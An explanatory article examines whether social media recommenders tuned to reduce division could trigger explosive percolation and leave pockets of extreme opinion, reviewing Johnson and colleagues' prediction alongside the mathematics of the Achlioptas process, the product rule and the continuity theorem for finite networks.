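# Can a recommender tuned for consensus cause explosive percolation of extreme opinions?

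## The claim and the ideas it rests on

In December 2017 a group led by the physicist Neil Johnson predicted that social media algorithms meant to bring people together would cause "explosive percolation", in which separate clusters of people abruptly merge into one large cluster. The group also predicted that new pockets of extreme opinion would be left outside that cluster. It was responding to Facebook's plans, in the summer of 2017, for features that create ties between people. The argument first appeared in a preprint, *Population polarization dynamics and next-generation social media algorithms* (Johnson, Manrique and colleagues, 2017). The group published an expanded version, *Emergent dynamics of extremes in a population driven by common information sources*, in *Scientific Reports* in August 2019. The prediction is surprising because more ties ought to leave fewer people cut off.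 In the model they eventually do, but the merging is sudden and people at the extremes are among the last to join.

### What Facebook announced

Johnson and colleagues cite "Facebook's summer 2017 announcement" without a reference. The likely source is the company's first Communities Summit, in Chicago on June 22, 2017. There, Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, replaced the company's mission of making the world "more open and connected" (SiliconANGLE, *Zuckerberg sets new mission for Facebook*, 2017) with a new one, to help people form communities and "bring the world closer together". He told CNN that giving people a voice was important but that "you also need to do this work of building common ground" (quoted in Huddleston, *Mark Zuckerberg's New Facebook Mission*, 2017).

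In *Our First Communities Summit and New Tools For Group Admins*, Jin (2017), a vice president of engineering at Facebook, listed modest new tools for the people who run groups. One was a test of group-to-group linking, which let an administrator recommend "similar or related groups" to members. Jin also set a goal of 1 billion people in "meaningful" groups, up from about 100 million. According to a news report on the summit, *Facebook wants to nudge you into 'meaningful' online groups*, the company counted a group as meaningful for anyone who spent at least 30 minutes a week in it, and changes to its recommendation algorithms had already raised the number of people in such groups by 50 percent in six months.

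Facebook had an automated system that created ties on a large scale, and the company hoped to make the world less divided. But the groups it promoted were for things like motorcycling, addiction recovery and neighborhood life, and Jin's announcement describes no tool that pairs people by political opinion. The model's two pairing rules, one linking similar people and the other linking dissimilar people, are Johnson and colleagues' own simplification of what such a system might do.

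### Networks, clusters and link density

A network here is a set of people and the links between them, such as friendships or follows. A cluster, or connected component, is a set of people who can all reach one another through links, directly or through others. Suppose ten people start with no links, and links then form between Ann and Ben, Ben and Cai, and Dee and Eli. There are now seven clusters: a trio, a pair and five people on their own. A link between Cai and Dee then merges the trio and the pair into a cluster of five. A link between Ann and Cai would not have changed the clusters, because they could already reach each other through Ben.

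Link density is the number of links added so far divided by the number of people, N. In the example, it is 0.3 after three links and 0.4 after four. Every link has two ends, so the average number of links per person is twice the link density. At a density of 0.5, the average person has one link.

### Percolation when links arrive at random

Percolation is the appearance of a giant cluster as links are added to a network. A cluster is "giant" if it holds a fixed share of all people however large the network is. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi worked out the basic case in 1960. They started with unconnected nodes, added links between randomly chosen pairs one at a time, and found that a giant cluster appears when the link density passes 0.5 links per node. Spencer's *The Giant Component* describes a typical computer run with a million nodes, in which the largest cluster had 168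 members after 400,000 links and 309,433 after 600,000.

Below the threshold the largest cluster grows only with the logarithm of N, so its share of the network shrinks toward zero as the network gets larger. Above the threshold a short argument gives the giant cluster's share, y. A person is outside the giant cluster only if none of that person's links leads into it. With links placed at random, the number of links per person follows a Poisson distribution with mean c, which is twice the link density, and each link leads into the giant cluster with probability y. The chance that none does is e^(−cy), which gives the equation

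1 − y = e^(−cy).

When c is 1 or less, the only solution is y = 0, so there is no giant cluster. For larger c there is also a positive solution, which is the giant cluster's share. At a link density of 0.6, that share is 31.4 percent, close to the 30.9 percent in Spencer's run.

| Link density | Average links per person | Share of people in the giant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.80 | none |
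| 0.50 | 1.00 | none |
| 0.51 | 1.02 | 4% |
| 0.55 | 1.10 | 18% |
| 0.60 | 1.20 | 31% |
| 0.75 | 1.50 | 58% |
| 1.00 | 2.00 | 80% |
| 1.50 | 3.00 | 94% |

The largest cluster's share rises from zero along a steep but smooth curve, and in a very large network no single link adds noticeably to it. In smaller networks, the early growth is less even. In another of Spencer's runs, with 100,000 nodes, the five largest clusters merged as the link density rose from about 0.52 to 0.53, and the largest cluster's share grew from 2.5 to 9 percent.

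Random links tend to join large clusters because large clusters have more members for a link to land on. The chance that the next link joins two particular clusters is proportional to the product of their sizes. D'Souza and Nagler (2015) compare this to the gravitational attraction between two masses in *Explosive Percolation*. There is normally only one giant cluster because two would soon merge. If two clusters each held a tenth of a million-person network, every new random link would have about a 2 percent chance of joining them, so they would probably merge within about a hundred links.

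The people outside the giant cluster take much longer to absorb. At a link density of 1.0, a fifth of the population is still outside it, and about 14 percent of people have no links. Random linking takes roughly seven links per person to connect everyone in a network of a million people. Ordinary percolation therefore leaves small clusters behind without any special algorithm.

In explosive percolation, a selection rule delays percolation, which then happens over a very small change in link density. At each step, several candidate links are compared and the rule determines which one is added. The best-known example, the product rule, favors links between small clusters, which counteracts the gravitational pull just described. D'Souza and Nagler, whose review Johnson and colleagues cite for the concept, treat explosive percolation as a general model of interventions that delay an outcome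 and make it more drastic when it comes.

### Opinion values and what counts as extreme

Johnson and colleagues give each person an opinion value p between 0 and 1. Everyone in their model receives the same news about the prospects of winning some limited benefit, and p is the chance that a person takes the news at face value and acts on it. Someone with p = 1 always follows the news, and someone with p = 0 always does the opposite. They then interpret p more broadly, as a person's ideology or position on a line between two sides. That is a considerable step, since a habit of distrusting the news is not obviously a position on the political spectrum. The 2017 preprint makes its predictions about sharing and voting conditional on p capturing ideology.

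An extreme opinion here is a value of p near 0 or 1. "Extreme" describes only the opinion's position, not hostility or violence. An extreme pocket is a small cluster outside the giant cluster whose average opinion value is near 0 or 1. The average can mislead, because a cluster of extreme people, half at 0 and half at 1, has an average of 0.5 and looks moderate.

The model bases the opinions people hold before the algorithm starts on research at Facebook. *Exposure to ideologically diverse news and opinion on Facebook* (Bakshy, Messing and Adamic, 2015) studied 10.1 million American users who had stated a political affiliation. It scored each "hard" news story (politics, world affairs and the like) by the average affiliation of the people who shared it. Affiliations ran from −2 for very liberal to 2 for very conservative, according to the company's summary of the research, *Exposure to Diverse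 Information on Facebook* (Bakshy, Adamic and Messing, 2015). Averaged over whole websites, stories from FoxNews.com scored +0.80 and those from HuffingtonPost.com −0.65. Most widely shared hard news had a clearly liberal or clearly conservative audience, so the distribution has a peak on each side.

Johnson and colleagues rescaled these scores to run from 0 to 1 and used the distribution as a population of people. But Bakshy and colleagues had plotted shares of stories, so a moderate who shared one story popular with liberals and another popular with conservatives would add to both humps. The data show that political news on Facebook had divided audiences, but not that individual users sat near the two ends.

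In this part of the model, opinion values also stay fixed while the simulated algorithm adds links, on the assumption that software can create links much faster than people change their minds. The "new pockets of extremes" in the prediction are therefore new groupings of people who already held extreme opinions.

### Adding links and changing exposure

Some recommenders suggest people to befriend or groups to join. Accepted suggestions add links to the network, and enough links can merge clusters. Others rank posts, which changes exposure, meaning what users see from the people and sources available to them, but can leave every link unchanged.

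Bakshy and colleagues measured the effects of friendship links and feed ranking separately. If users got hard news from random others, about 45 percent of what liberals saw and 40 percent of what conservatives saw would have come from the other side. Friendship links lowered those figures to 24 and 35 percent among the stories that users' own friends shared. Facebook's ranking then made a story from the other side less likely to appear than one from the user's own side, by 8 percent for liberals and 5 percent for conservatives. In that sample, links affected the mix of news far more than ranking did, but the sample included only users who volunteered an affiliation, and the ranking dates from 2014.

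Recent research covers both kinds. Veider, Jäger and Tang (2026), in *How Recommendation Algorithms Shape Social Networks*, model recommenders that change who is connected to whom. They compare connecting people with anyone who shares their opinion against connecting them only with friends of friends. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026) describes a test on the social network Bluesky of a feed algorithm that changes exposure by holding down posts from extreme users, so that the feed better represents the overall conversation.

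A consensus-seeking ranking is any ranking or recommendation whose objective includes lowering division between users. This covers both kinds of recommender, including bridging-based ranking, which promotes content approved by people who usually disagree. Johnson and colleagues' prediction is about adding links. It extends to a feed ranking only if exposure has the same effect as a link, or if users make and drop connections because of what the feed shows them.

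### Four steps in the claim

The idea of an "explosive percolation of extreme opinions" runs together two events that can happen separately. In Johnson and colleagues' simulations the large cluster that forms abruptly has an average opinion near the middle of the scale, and the extremes are in small clusters that it has not yet absorbed. For the whole prediction to hold on a real platform, four things have to be true:

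1. **The recommender delays mergers.** Its choice of links has to keep clusters small for longer than random linking would, so that the giant cluster appears at a link density above 0.5. This is not a given. The rules in the model compare people's opinions and take no account of the size of their clusters.

2. **The delayed merger is abrupt.** The giant cluster has to grow over a much smaller change in link density than it does under random linking. Ordinary percolation already looks sudden on a coarse graph, as Spencer's million-node run shows, so the comparison has to be with that curve and not with steady growth.

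3. **What emerges or remains is extreme.** Either the giant cluster itself or the clusters outside it must have an average opinion near 0 or 1. Since random linking leaves small clusters too, the test is whether the recommender leaves more extreme ones. A person with no links forms a cluster of one, whose average is simply that person's opinion, and in a population that starts out divided many such clusters will be extreme by chance.

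4. **Real platforms behave enough like the model.** The simulation starts with no links and adds them one by one between people whose opinions stay put. Facebook had nearly 2 billion monthly users in 2017, most of them with friends on the site already, and they could ignore a suggestion, leave a group or change their minds.

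## How holding back large clusters makes them merge suddenly

Percolation turns explosive when the rule for adding links holds back large clusters. The usual way to build such a rule is to compare two random links at each step instead of accepting whichever link comes up, as the computer scientist Dimitris Achlioptas proposed in 2000. The idea has a precedent in computing, where sending each new job to the less busy of two randomly picked servers keeps queues much more even than picking a single server at random.

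### The Achlioptas process and the product rule

An Achlioptas process starts with N people and no links, and repeats four steps:

1. Draw two candidate links at random.
2. Look up the sizes of the clusters that each link would join.
3. Add the link that the selection rule favors.
4. Discard the other link, which may come up again in a later draw.

The product rule multiplies the sizes of the two clusters that each candidate link would join, then adds the link with the smaller product. D'Souza and Nagler (2015) give an example in *Anomalous critical and supercritical phenomena in explosive percolation*, the published version of their review. One candidate would join clusters of 3 and 16 people, and the other would join two clusters of 2. The products are 48 and 4, so the rule adds the second link, creating a cluster of 4 instead of one of 19.

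The sum rule compares the sizes of the merged clusters instead. The two rules usually select the same link. *Explosive percolation in random graphs*, a set of lecture slides by D'Souza, gives an exception in which one link would join clusters of 7 and 2 and the other would join two clusters of 4. The product rule adds the first link because 14 is less than 16, even though this makes the larger cluster. The sum rule would add the second. Both rules lead to explosive percolation, but the sum rule delays it less.

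A candidate link can also connect two nodes in the same cluster, which merges nothing. Taken literally, the product rule scores such a link as the square of the cluster's size, so it rarely adds one to a large cluster. But these links could also be given priority, since they don't make any cluster larger. *Emergence of biconnected clusters in explosive percolation* (Yang and Li, 2024) simulated both versions and an intermediate one. All three approached the same threshold in large networks, 0.888449 links per node, because links inside clusters are very rare until the giant cluster appears.

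### The 2009 simulations

Achlioptas, D'Souza and Spencer (2009), in *Explosive Percolation in Random Networks*, simulated the product rule on networks of up to about 60 million nodes. The giant cluster appeared at about 0.888 links per node, compared with 0.5 under random linking. To measure how abruptly it grew, they counted the links added as the largest cluster went from √N members to N/2, where N is the number of nodes. In a network of 60 million nodes, that means growing from about 7,700 members to 30 million.

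Random linking needs about 0.2N links for that growth, or 12 million in the largest networks. The product rule needed between 1 and 1.5 times N^(2/3) links, according to data in D'Souza's slides, which is at most about 230,000 in the largest networks. Link density therefore rises by less than 0.004 under the product rule, compared with about 0.2 under random linking. The contrast is weaker in smaller networks because N^(2/3) shrinks more slowly than N. With a million nodes, the product rule raises link density by 0.010 to 0.015.

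The delay does not make the eventual giant cluster much smaller. At a link density of 0.888, random linking would already have put about 72 percent of people in its largest cluster. D'Souza and Nagler plot a million-node run in which the product rule's largest cluster rises almost vertically to about the same level as under random linking.

Achlioptas and colleagues concluded that the transition was discontinuous, but Riordan and Warnke (2012) proved in *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* that it is continuous. The test used to measure abruptness was also unreliable. Bastas, Giazitzidis and colleagues (2013) point out in *Explosive Percolation: Unusual Transitions of a Simple Model* that ordinary percolation on a square grid passes the same test, though its transition is known to be continuous. The simulations are still good evidence of very abrupt growth in networks of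 the sizes they covered.

### Why growth is slow and then fast

Random links favor large clusters, so a cluster that is already larger than the others tends to outgrow them. Comparing two candidate links removes most of that advantage, but only while clusters are small.

The effect appears under a simplified rule that lets the largest cluster grow only if both candidate links would enlarge it. If that cluster holds a share x of all people, a random link connects it to someone outside with probability 2x(1 − x). The probability that both candidates do so is the square of that.

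| Largest cluster's share | Chance that a random link enlarges it | Chance with two candidates | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.0004% | 500-fold |
| 1% | 2% | 0.04% | 50-fold |
| 10% | 18% | 3.2% | 5.6-fold |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 2-fold |

The rule holds back large clusters much less than small ones. It almost stops a cluster with a thousandth of the population from growing, but only halves the growth of one with half the population.

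Links added under the product rule seldom enlarge the biggest clusters. They build up the smaller ones instead, so many clusters reach similar sizes. Each link that joins two clusters lowers the number of clusters by one, so at the product rule's threshold there are about 0.11N clusters, with an average of nine people each. At the threshold for random linking there are about 0.5N, with an average of two.

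### The powder keg

Friedman and Landsberg (2009), in *Construction and Analysis of Random Networks with Explosive Percolation*, called this stock of mid-sized clusters a powder keg. Together the clusters hold a substantial share of the network, though each holds a negligible one. In simulations of the sum rule on a network of N people, they counted the people in clusters of at least N^0.4 members when the largest cluster reached √N. In a network of a million, these clusters have about 250 to 1,000 members. There can be at most about 4,000 of them, so fewer than 4,000 well-placed links, or 0.004 per person, would merge them all.

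Suppose that 1,000 people are in ten separate clusters of 100. Building those clusters took at least 990 links, since each cluster needs at least 99, and the largest cluster never held more than a tenth of the population during that time. Nine more links can connect everyone if each joins two separate clusters. If the links are random, it takes about 15, because some connect people who are already in the same cluster. The last cluster takes the longest to join, since a random link has only an 18 percent chance of connecting it to the other 900 people. Even so, the largest cluster grows from 10 to 100 percent of the population while link density rises by only about 0.015.

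Friedman and Landsberg argue that once the powder keg exists, almost any way of adding links will set off the merger, and that the selection rule matters because it builds the powder keg. A platform that noticed the danger late and went back to random suggestions would therefore not prevent the merger, and would probably make it happen sooner, because random links favor the larger clusters.

Friedman and Landsberg analyzed two extreme rules that show how much the preparation matters. One always links the two largest clusters, and the other always links the two smallest. With 1,024 people, the largest-first rule adds one person at a time to a single cluster, which takes 480 links to grow from 32 members to 512. The smallest-first rule puts everyone in pairs, then fours, then eights, and so on. Its largest cluster grows from 32 members to 512 in about 60 links. After 1,022 links, two clusters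 of 512 remain, and the next link joins them.

*Criterion for explosive percolation transitions on complex networks* (2011) gives a stricter definition, based on how the powder keg changes as networks grow without limit. It counts a transition as explosive if the number of clusters at its onset grows more slowly than N. The smallest-first rule meets this criterion, but the product rule does not, because at least 0.11N clusters always remain at its threshold. The product rule therefore has a powder keg only in networks of limited size.

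### Delay without an abrupt merger

A rule can delay percolation without making it explosive. Tom Bohman and Alan Frieze analyzed an earlier rule that uses two candidates but favors only isolated people. If the first candidate joins two people who have no links, the rule adds it. Otherwise it adds the second candidate, regardless of whom it joins. They proved that no giant cluster exists at a link density of 0.535, so the rule delays percolation.

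But the growth that follows is no more abrupt than under random linking. In D'Souza's data, the largest cluster takes about 0.2N links to grow from √N members to N/2 in both cases. The Bohman-Frieze rule treats a pair and a cluster of a million alike, so it does nothing to stop large clusters from merging with each other. *Critical behavior of two-choice rules, a class of Achlioptas processes* (Hoagland and Durrett, 2023) describes proofs that every "bounded-size" rule, meaning one that ignores differences in size above some fixed number, behaves like random linking near the threshold. A recommender that found first friends for new users and otherwise made random suggestions would be in this class.

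### A size cap and several giant clusters

Bohman, Frieze and Nicholas Wormald devised a stronger rule, which considers one random link at a time and caps the size of clusters, starting at two people. The rule accepts any link that keeps the merged cluster within the cap. It rejects any other link if the share of links accepted so far meets a required minimum. Otherwise, the cap rises one person at a time, and the minimum falls toward one-half, until the rule can either accept the link or reject it.

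Chen and D'Souza (2010), in *Explosive percolation with multiple giant components*, simulated this rule and found that two giant clusters appear together, at 0.976 links per node. One held 57 percent of the network and the other 40.5 percent, and they stayed apart indefinitely. At those sizes, at least 51 percent of random links fall inside a cluster and merge nothing. Accepting those links alone meets the minimum of one-half, so the rule can keep rejecting every link between the two giants.

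A lower minimum produces more giant clusters. With a minimum of 30 percent, Chen and D'Souza found three, containing 41, 32 and 27 percent of the network. *Analysis on the evolution process of BFW-like model with explosive percolation* (2012) derives the general rule that a minimum above 1/(m + 1) and no higher than 1/m leaves m giant clusters.

The two giant clusters stay separate only if there are enough links within clusters, which merge nothing. When Chen and D'Souza drew only links between different clusters, the two giants coexisted for a few more links and then merged, and a single link added 40.5 percent of the network to the largest cluster. A strict limit on cluster size can therefore produce a few large blocs. Johnson and colleagues predict a different kind of division, in which small extreme pockets surround one central cluster.

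### Overtaking and repeated jumps

The largest cluster in a network changes mainly when it absorbs a smaller cluster or when two smaller clusters merge and overtake it. If the two largest clusters are the same size, they can also merge and double. Nagler, Levina and Timme (2011) proved in *Impact of Single Links in Competitive Percolation* that if the largest cluster cannot absorb a smaller one until only two clusters are left, some single link must add a fixed share of the whole network to the largest cluster.

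Once a cluster holds a share s of more than half the network, no other cluster can overtake it. If it became the largest by overtaking another, it formed from two clusters that were each smaller than the previous largest. That previous largest cluster is still separate, so it holds at most 1 − s. Therefore s is less than 2(1 − s), which makes it less than two-thirds. The new largest cluster cannot grow again until only one other cluster remains, and the link that joins them then adds more than a third of the network at once. If the largest cluster instead passed half the network by doubling in size, the link that doubled it added more than a quarter of the network.

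The largest jump under the Bohman-Frieze-Wormald rule happens when the second and third largest clusters merge and overtake the largest. *Deriving an underlying mechanism for discontinuous percolation* (2011) derives the same overtaking mechanism for another rule that examines one link at a time. The product rule cannot prevent the largest cluster from absorbing smaller ones, because both of its random candidate links may connect the largest cluster to a smaller one.

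Overtaking can also happen more than once. D'Souza and Nagler describe a "devil's staircase" rule, which draws three people at random and either merges clusters of equal or similar size or adds a link inside a cluster. The giant cluster first appears smoothly and then grows in a series of jumps. The size and timing of these jumps differ from run to run, even in the limit of an infinitely large network, so the rule and the link density are not enough to predict the next one. *Unstable supercritical discontinuous percolation transitions* (2013) finds a similar sequence in the size-cap model, where at some settings several giant clusters appear together, coexist for a while and then merge in a second abrupt transition.

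### Which rules suppress large clusters

D'Souza and Nagler draw the general lesson that small repeated interventions to delay an outcome can make it abrupt, but this does not apply to every intervention. Repeated intervention under the Bohman-Frieze rule also delays the outcome but does not make it abrupt. Whether the outcome is abrupt depends on which links the intervention holds back.

Friedman and Landsberg propose a test based on f, the share of people in clusters with at least a/2 members. A link can create a cluster of size a only if at least one of its ends is in such a cluster, which for a random link has a probability of about 2f when f is small. Under the sum rule, both candidate links must meet this condition, so the probability is about 4f². They conjecture that a rule is explosive if the probability falls as a power of f greater than 1, which means that it takes at least two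 unlucky draws to make a large cluster.

The squared probability also explains how the powder keg forms. Fewer than N joining links are available in total, so the expected number of clusters of size a is at most about 4Nf². For even one to appear, the number of people in clusters half that size must first reach roughly √N. Large clusters therefore cannot appear until there is a stock of clusters nearly as large. Random linking has no such requirement, so one cluster can outgrow the rest. Friedman and Landsberg's full argument is partly heuristic, but their simulations of several rules agree with it.

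A rule can pass the test without always choosing the smallest cluster. Hoagland and Durrett analyze rules that draw several people, pick one by the size of their cluster, and repeat this for the other end of the link. Picking the person whose cluster is the middle of three in size gives the same mathematical relations near the threshold as picking the person in the smaller of two clusters. Both rules pick someone in a large cluster only if at least two of the people drawn are in large clusters. Picking the person in the largest cluster fails the test because it needs only one such person in the draw.

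Friedman and Landsberg acknowledge that social networks don't normally work by comparing two unrelated links. In one of their more realistic variants, two people consider a link, and each compares the other with a randomly drawn alternative. The link forms only if, in both comparisons, the other person is in a smaller cluster than the alternative. Percolation is explosive under this rule, but not if only one of the two makes the comparison.

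That one-sided version resembles a recommender that compares two possible friends for a user, and the evidence on it is mixed. D'Souza's slides report a narrow window for the adjacent-edge rule, a very similar rule that links a random person to whichever of two candidates is in the smaller cluster. But that window covers growth up to a fifth of the network, while Friedman and Landsberg's standard measure covers growth up to half. Both results could be right if the largest cluster grows abruptly at first and more gradually after that.

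| Rule | Link density at the threshold | Growth of the giant cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Random linking | 0.5 | gradual |
| Bohman-Frieze | above 0.535 | gradual |
| Adjacent-edge | 0.796 | abrupt up to at least a fifth of the network |
| Product rule | 0.888 | abrupt |
| Bohman-Frieze-Wormald, minimum of one-half | 0.976 | abrupt, with two giant clusters |
| Smallest two clusters first | close to 1 | abrupt, up to the whole network |

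Suppression can also come from people's habits, without any algorithm that compares links. *Explosive Percolation in Social and Physical Networks* (Friedman and Nishimura, 2009) assumes that people who already belong to a large cluster have less reason to seek new ties. If a person's chance of forming a link is inversely proportional to the size of their cluster, every cluster, large or small, is equally likely to take part in the next merger. Friedman and Nishimura prove that percolation is then explosive, at a link density close to 1. They do not test their assumption about people's behavior against data.

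None of these rules uses opinions, and suppressing clusters by size doesn't particularly tend to leave isolated people behind. The product rule tends to bring such people in early, because a link between two people with no other ties has a product of 1, the lowest possible. If small extreme clusters survive the merger, something other than the suppression of large clusters must be the cause. The 2019 model's alignment rule links the two most similar people in a random sample, so it can suppress large clusters only if choosing people by opinion happens to steer links away from them.

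## When the jump is real: number of candidates and size of the network

The transition under the product rule is continuous, although it seemed discontinuous in the 2009 simulations by Achlioptas and colleagues. In a discontinuous transition, a single link enlarges the giant cluster by a fixed share of the network, however large the network is. Under the product rule, that share shrinks to zero as the network grows without limit, but so slowly that a network the size of the largest social platforms would probably still have a large jump.

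### The first argument for continuity

Da Costa, Dorogovtsev and colleagues (2010) made the first challenge in *"Explosive Percolation" Transition is Actually Continuous*. They studied a rule that is easier to analyze than the product rule. It draws two people at random and keeps the one in the smaller cluster, does the same with a second pair, and links the two people it kept. This amounts to picking the link with the smallest product from four possible links, while the product rule picks from two. They reasoned that if even this rule gave a continuous transition, the product rule must give one too.

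Simulation could not settle whether the jump is real. Da Costa and colleagues ran their rule on 2 billion nodes, about as many as Facebook had users in 2017, and the giant cluster still seemed to appear in a single jump. A closer look near the threshold suggested that the cluster grows continuously from zero, but the data did not rule out a jump of up to 5 percent of the network.

They therefore turned to equations for an infinitely large network, one for each cluster size, and solved the first million numerically. The threshold came out at 0.9232 links per node. Just above it, the giant cluster's share S grows as

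S ∝ (t − t_c)^β, with β ≈ 0.0555,

where t is the link density and t_c is the threshold. Under random linking β is 1, so the share starts to rise in a straight line. With β at 0.0555 the share also starts from zero, but it rises almost vertically. Leaving out a constant factor, it reaches 46 percent when the link density is only a millionth above the threshold.

Da Costa and colleagues also gave an analytical argument for continuity. Their conclusion was correct, but Riordan and Warnke considered the argument far from a proof. It dealt with only one rule, which was not the product rule, and it assumed the continuity it was supposed to establish.

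### The continuity theorem

Riordan and Warnke's theorem applies to any rule that draws a fixed number of random people at each step and chooses which links to add among them. The rule must add at least one link unless two of those people are already in the same cluster. A rule that compares m candidate links draws 2m people, two for each link.

Let L(i) be the size of the largest cluster after i steps. Choose any share δ above zero, and any two functions f(N) and g(N) that grow more slowly than N. The theorem is that the probability of finding steps i and j with

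L(i) ≤ f(N), L(j) ≥ δN and j ≤ i + g(N)

tends to zero as N grows without limit. In other words, the largest cluster cannot go from a negligible share of the network to a fixed share while link density rises by a negligible amount. This also rules out a single link that creates a giant cluster all at once.

The theorem allows the rule to use any information about the network so far, not only cluster sizes. Johnson and colleagues' alignment rule, which compares opinions, must therefore also give a continuous transition if its sample size stays fixed as N grows.

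The theorem covers only the first appearance of a giant cluster, so the devil's staircase rule can still produce later jumps. For rules that choose between random links, such as the product rule, Riordan and Warnke prove that later jumps also vanish in the limit and that two giant clusters cannot coexist.

The proof shows that a powder keg cannot last long enough. If it holds a share c of all people, all 2m endpoints of the candidate links fall inside it with probability c^(2m). When that happens, every candidate link almost certainly joins two clusters in the powder keg, so the rule has to merge two of them regardless of how it chooses among the links.

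If c is 0.5 and the rule compares two links, this happens in 1 step out of 16. If the powder keg consists of clusters of 1,000 people, there are N/2,000 of them, and forced mergers alone would use them up in about 16 × N/2,000 links, which raises link density by 0.008. With clusters of a million people, the increase is 0.000008, so larger clusters have to merge sooner.

But clusters cannot all vanish quickly either. With two candidate links, a cluster of k people has at most about a 4k/N chance of gaining a link at each step, so about 2 percent of such clusters would remain untouched while link density rose by 1/k. A discontinuous transition would need a large stock of small clusters, followed by stocks of successively larger ones, each shortly before the giant cluster appears. Some clusters from every stock would remain at the threshold. With enough of these size ranges, the remaining clusters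 would together contain more people than the network does, which is impossible.

### Why the proof does not reassure a finite platform

Forced mergers become much rarer as the number of candidates rises. With ten candidate links and half of all people in the powder keg, all twenty endpoints fall inside it about once in a million steps. Forced mergers alone would then need about 500 links per person to combine clusters of 1,000 people, but a rule that merges two clusters at nearly every step connects everyone after about one link per person. Each cluster would need to hold tens of millions of people for forced mergers alone to combine them all within 0.01 links per person.

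Even with two candidates, the theorem guarantees very little about networks of realistic size. Riordan and Warnke give a formula for a lower bound on the number of links the largest cluster needs to grow from a small share of the network to a larger one. For growth from just under 1 percent to 50 percent, the formula gives N divided by a number whose digit count itself has more than 30,000 digits. The true minimum is presumably much higher, but the proof works by contradiction and, as Hoagland and Durrett point out, yields little quantitative information.

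The best guide to finite networks is therefore the measured size of the jump. In *A new route to Explosive Percolation*, Manna and Chatterjee (2009) measured the largest increase in the giant cluster's share caused by any single link under the product rule. This jump shrank as N^(−0.065), where N is the number of nodes, and its extrapolated value at infinite N was zero to within 0.001. *Impact of Single Links in Competitive Percolation* found the same exponent for the sum rule with two candidate links, in simulations of up to 67 million nodes. With three candidates, the jump shrank more slowly, as N^(−0.021).

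Under random linking, the jump shrinks much faster as the network grows, scaling as N^(−1/3). The largest clusters at the threshold have on the order of N^(2/3) members, so a link that merges two of them adds about N^(2/3)/N = N^(−1/3) to the giant cluster's share of the network.

| Rule | Exponent | N^(−exponent) for 3 billion people | Jump remaining when N grows from 1 million to 3 billion | Growth in N that halves the jump |
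|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random linking | 1/3 | 0.0007 | 7% | 8 times |
| Product rule, two candidates | 0.065 | 0.24 | 59% | 43,000 times |
| Sum rule, three candidates | 0.021 | 0.63 | 85% | 200 trillion times |

The figures for 3 billion people omit a constant factor that differs from rule to rule, so they are not the actual sizes of the jumps. The last two columns do not depend on that factor, but they rely on the measured trends continuing beyond the sizes simulated. A network of 3 billion is about 45 times the largest size simulated.

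D'Souza and Nagler estimate that jumps remain substantial in any network of fewer than about 10^18 nodes, more than 100 million times the world's population. They follow da Costa and colleagues in reasoning that adding one link to a network of N nodes raises link density by 1/N, so one link past the threshold, the giant cluster's share is about (1/N)^β. If β is 1/18 and N is 10^18, that share is 10 percent.

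This estimate is for da Costa and colleagues' rule, not the product rule, and it too leaves out a constant factor. It also treats the threshold as a sharp point, although the transition in a finite network is spread over many links. For random linking, the same reasoning would give a jump of 1/N, much smaller than the actual N^(−1/3). Da Costa and colleagues estimate that the width of the transition under their rule shrinks as N^(−0.818). Including this width raises the estimated jump at 10^18 nodes from 10 to about 15 percent, so the 10 percent figure is, if anything, too low.

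### More candidates, slower decay

Comparing more people makes β even smaller. Da Costa and colleagues' rule can draw any fixed number of people for each end of the link and keep the one in the smallest cluster. Hoagland and Durrett collect the results:

| People compared for each end | Link density at the threshold | β |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (random linking) | 0.500 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.923 | 0.0555 |
| 3 | 0.982 | 0.0104 |
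| 4 | 0.995 | 0.0024 |

Each additional person, up to 20, divides β by about four. With three people for each end of a link, D'Souza and Nagler calculate a 10 percent jump at 10^96 nodes. That is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so continuity has no practical meaning for such a rule.

Materials research has found a similar result. *Explosive connectivity and mechanical rigidity in cubic lattice structures* (2025) simulates the growth of connections in a three-dimensional grid. It reports that with eight or more candidates, the largest jump stayed at about the same share of the structure at every size tested. The paper calls the transition mathematically continuous but physically equivalent to a discontinuous one.

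The number of candidates matters because it limits how often the largest cluster can absorb a smaller one. *Impact of Single Links in Competitive Percolation* isolates this effect in a model that merges the largest cluster with the smallest with probability p, and otherwise merges the two smallest. When p is zero, this is the smallest-first rule, whose jump is half the network at any size. For any p above zero, the jump shrinks to zero as the network grows, at a rate that depends on p. When p is 5 percent, the decay exponent is 0.036, so the size-dependent factor in the jump is still 0.45 at 3 billion people. When p is 45 percent, the exponent is 0.33, about the same as for random linking. A finite platform can therefore still have a large jump if its largest cluster only rarely absorbs others.

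Adding candidates is unlikely to make a bounded-size rule explosive. Waagen and D'Souza (2014), in *Given enough choice, simple local rules percolate discontinuously*, consider a rule that favors clusters up to a fixed size M and otherwise links people at random. With unlimited choice, it first gathers almost everyone into clusters of between M and 2M people. It then behaves like random linking between those clusters, and the giant cluster grows continuously. A recommender using such a rule could therefore still produce a continuous transition, even if it scores thousands of possible friends.

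### Rules with a truly discontinuous jump

The continuity theorem requires a fixed number of candidates. Riordan and Warnke showed that the transition can be discontinuous if the number grows with N, however slowly. For example, it could grow as the logarithm of the logarithm of N, which is about 3.1 for 3 billion people and 3.7 for 10^18. The distinction between a fixed and a growing number applies only to a series of ever larger networks, so a rule that compares four candidates on a single platform at its current size could fit either case.

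Waagen and D'Souza simulated a rule of this type that draws about 17 people from a network of 100,000, or about 20 from a million, and links the two in the smallest clusters. In both cases the largest cluster grew from 10 to 90 percent of the network in fewer than ten links. They note that some researchers consider this kind of discontinuity trivial because it happens after almost as many links as there are people, when there are hardly any separate clusters left to merge.

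They also found a discontinuous rule that does not use cluster size. It draws a number of people that grows with N and links two who have no links, if the draw includes two such people. Otherwise it links two who have exactly one link each or, if it can't, two people at random. The first N/2 links put nearly everyone in pairs. Since each member of a pair has one link, the next links join pairs end to end into chains of four, then join those into longer chains. Every chain has two ends, so long chains are no more likely to grow than short ones.

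The preference for people with one link is essential. If the rule favors only people with no links, the giant cluster appears continuously at a link density of 0.75. If the rule also favors people with one link, the cluster appears at a density close to 1, and Waagen and D'Souza prove that most of its growth takes on the order of N/k links, where k is the number of people drawn.

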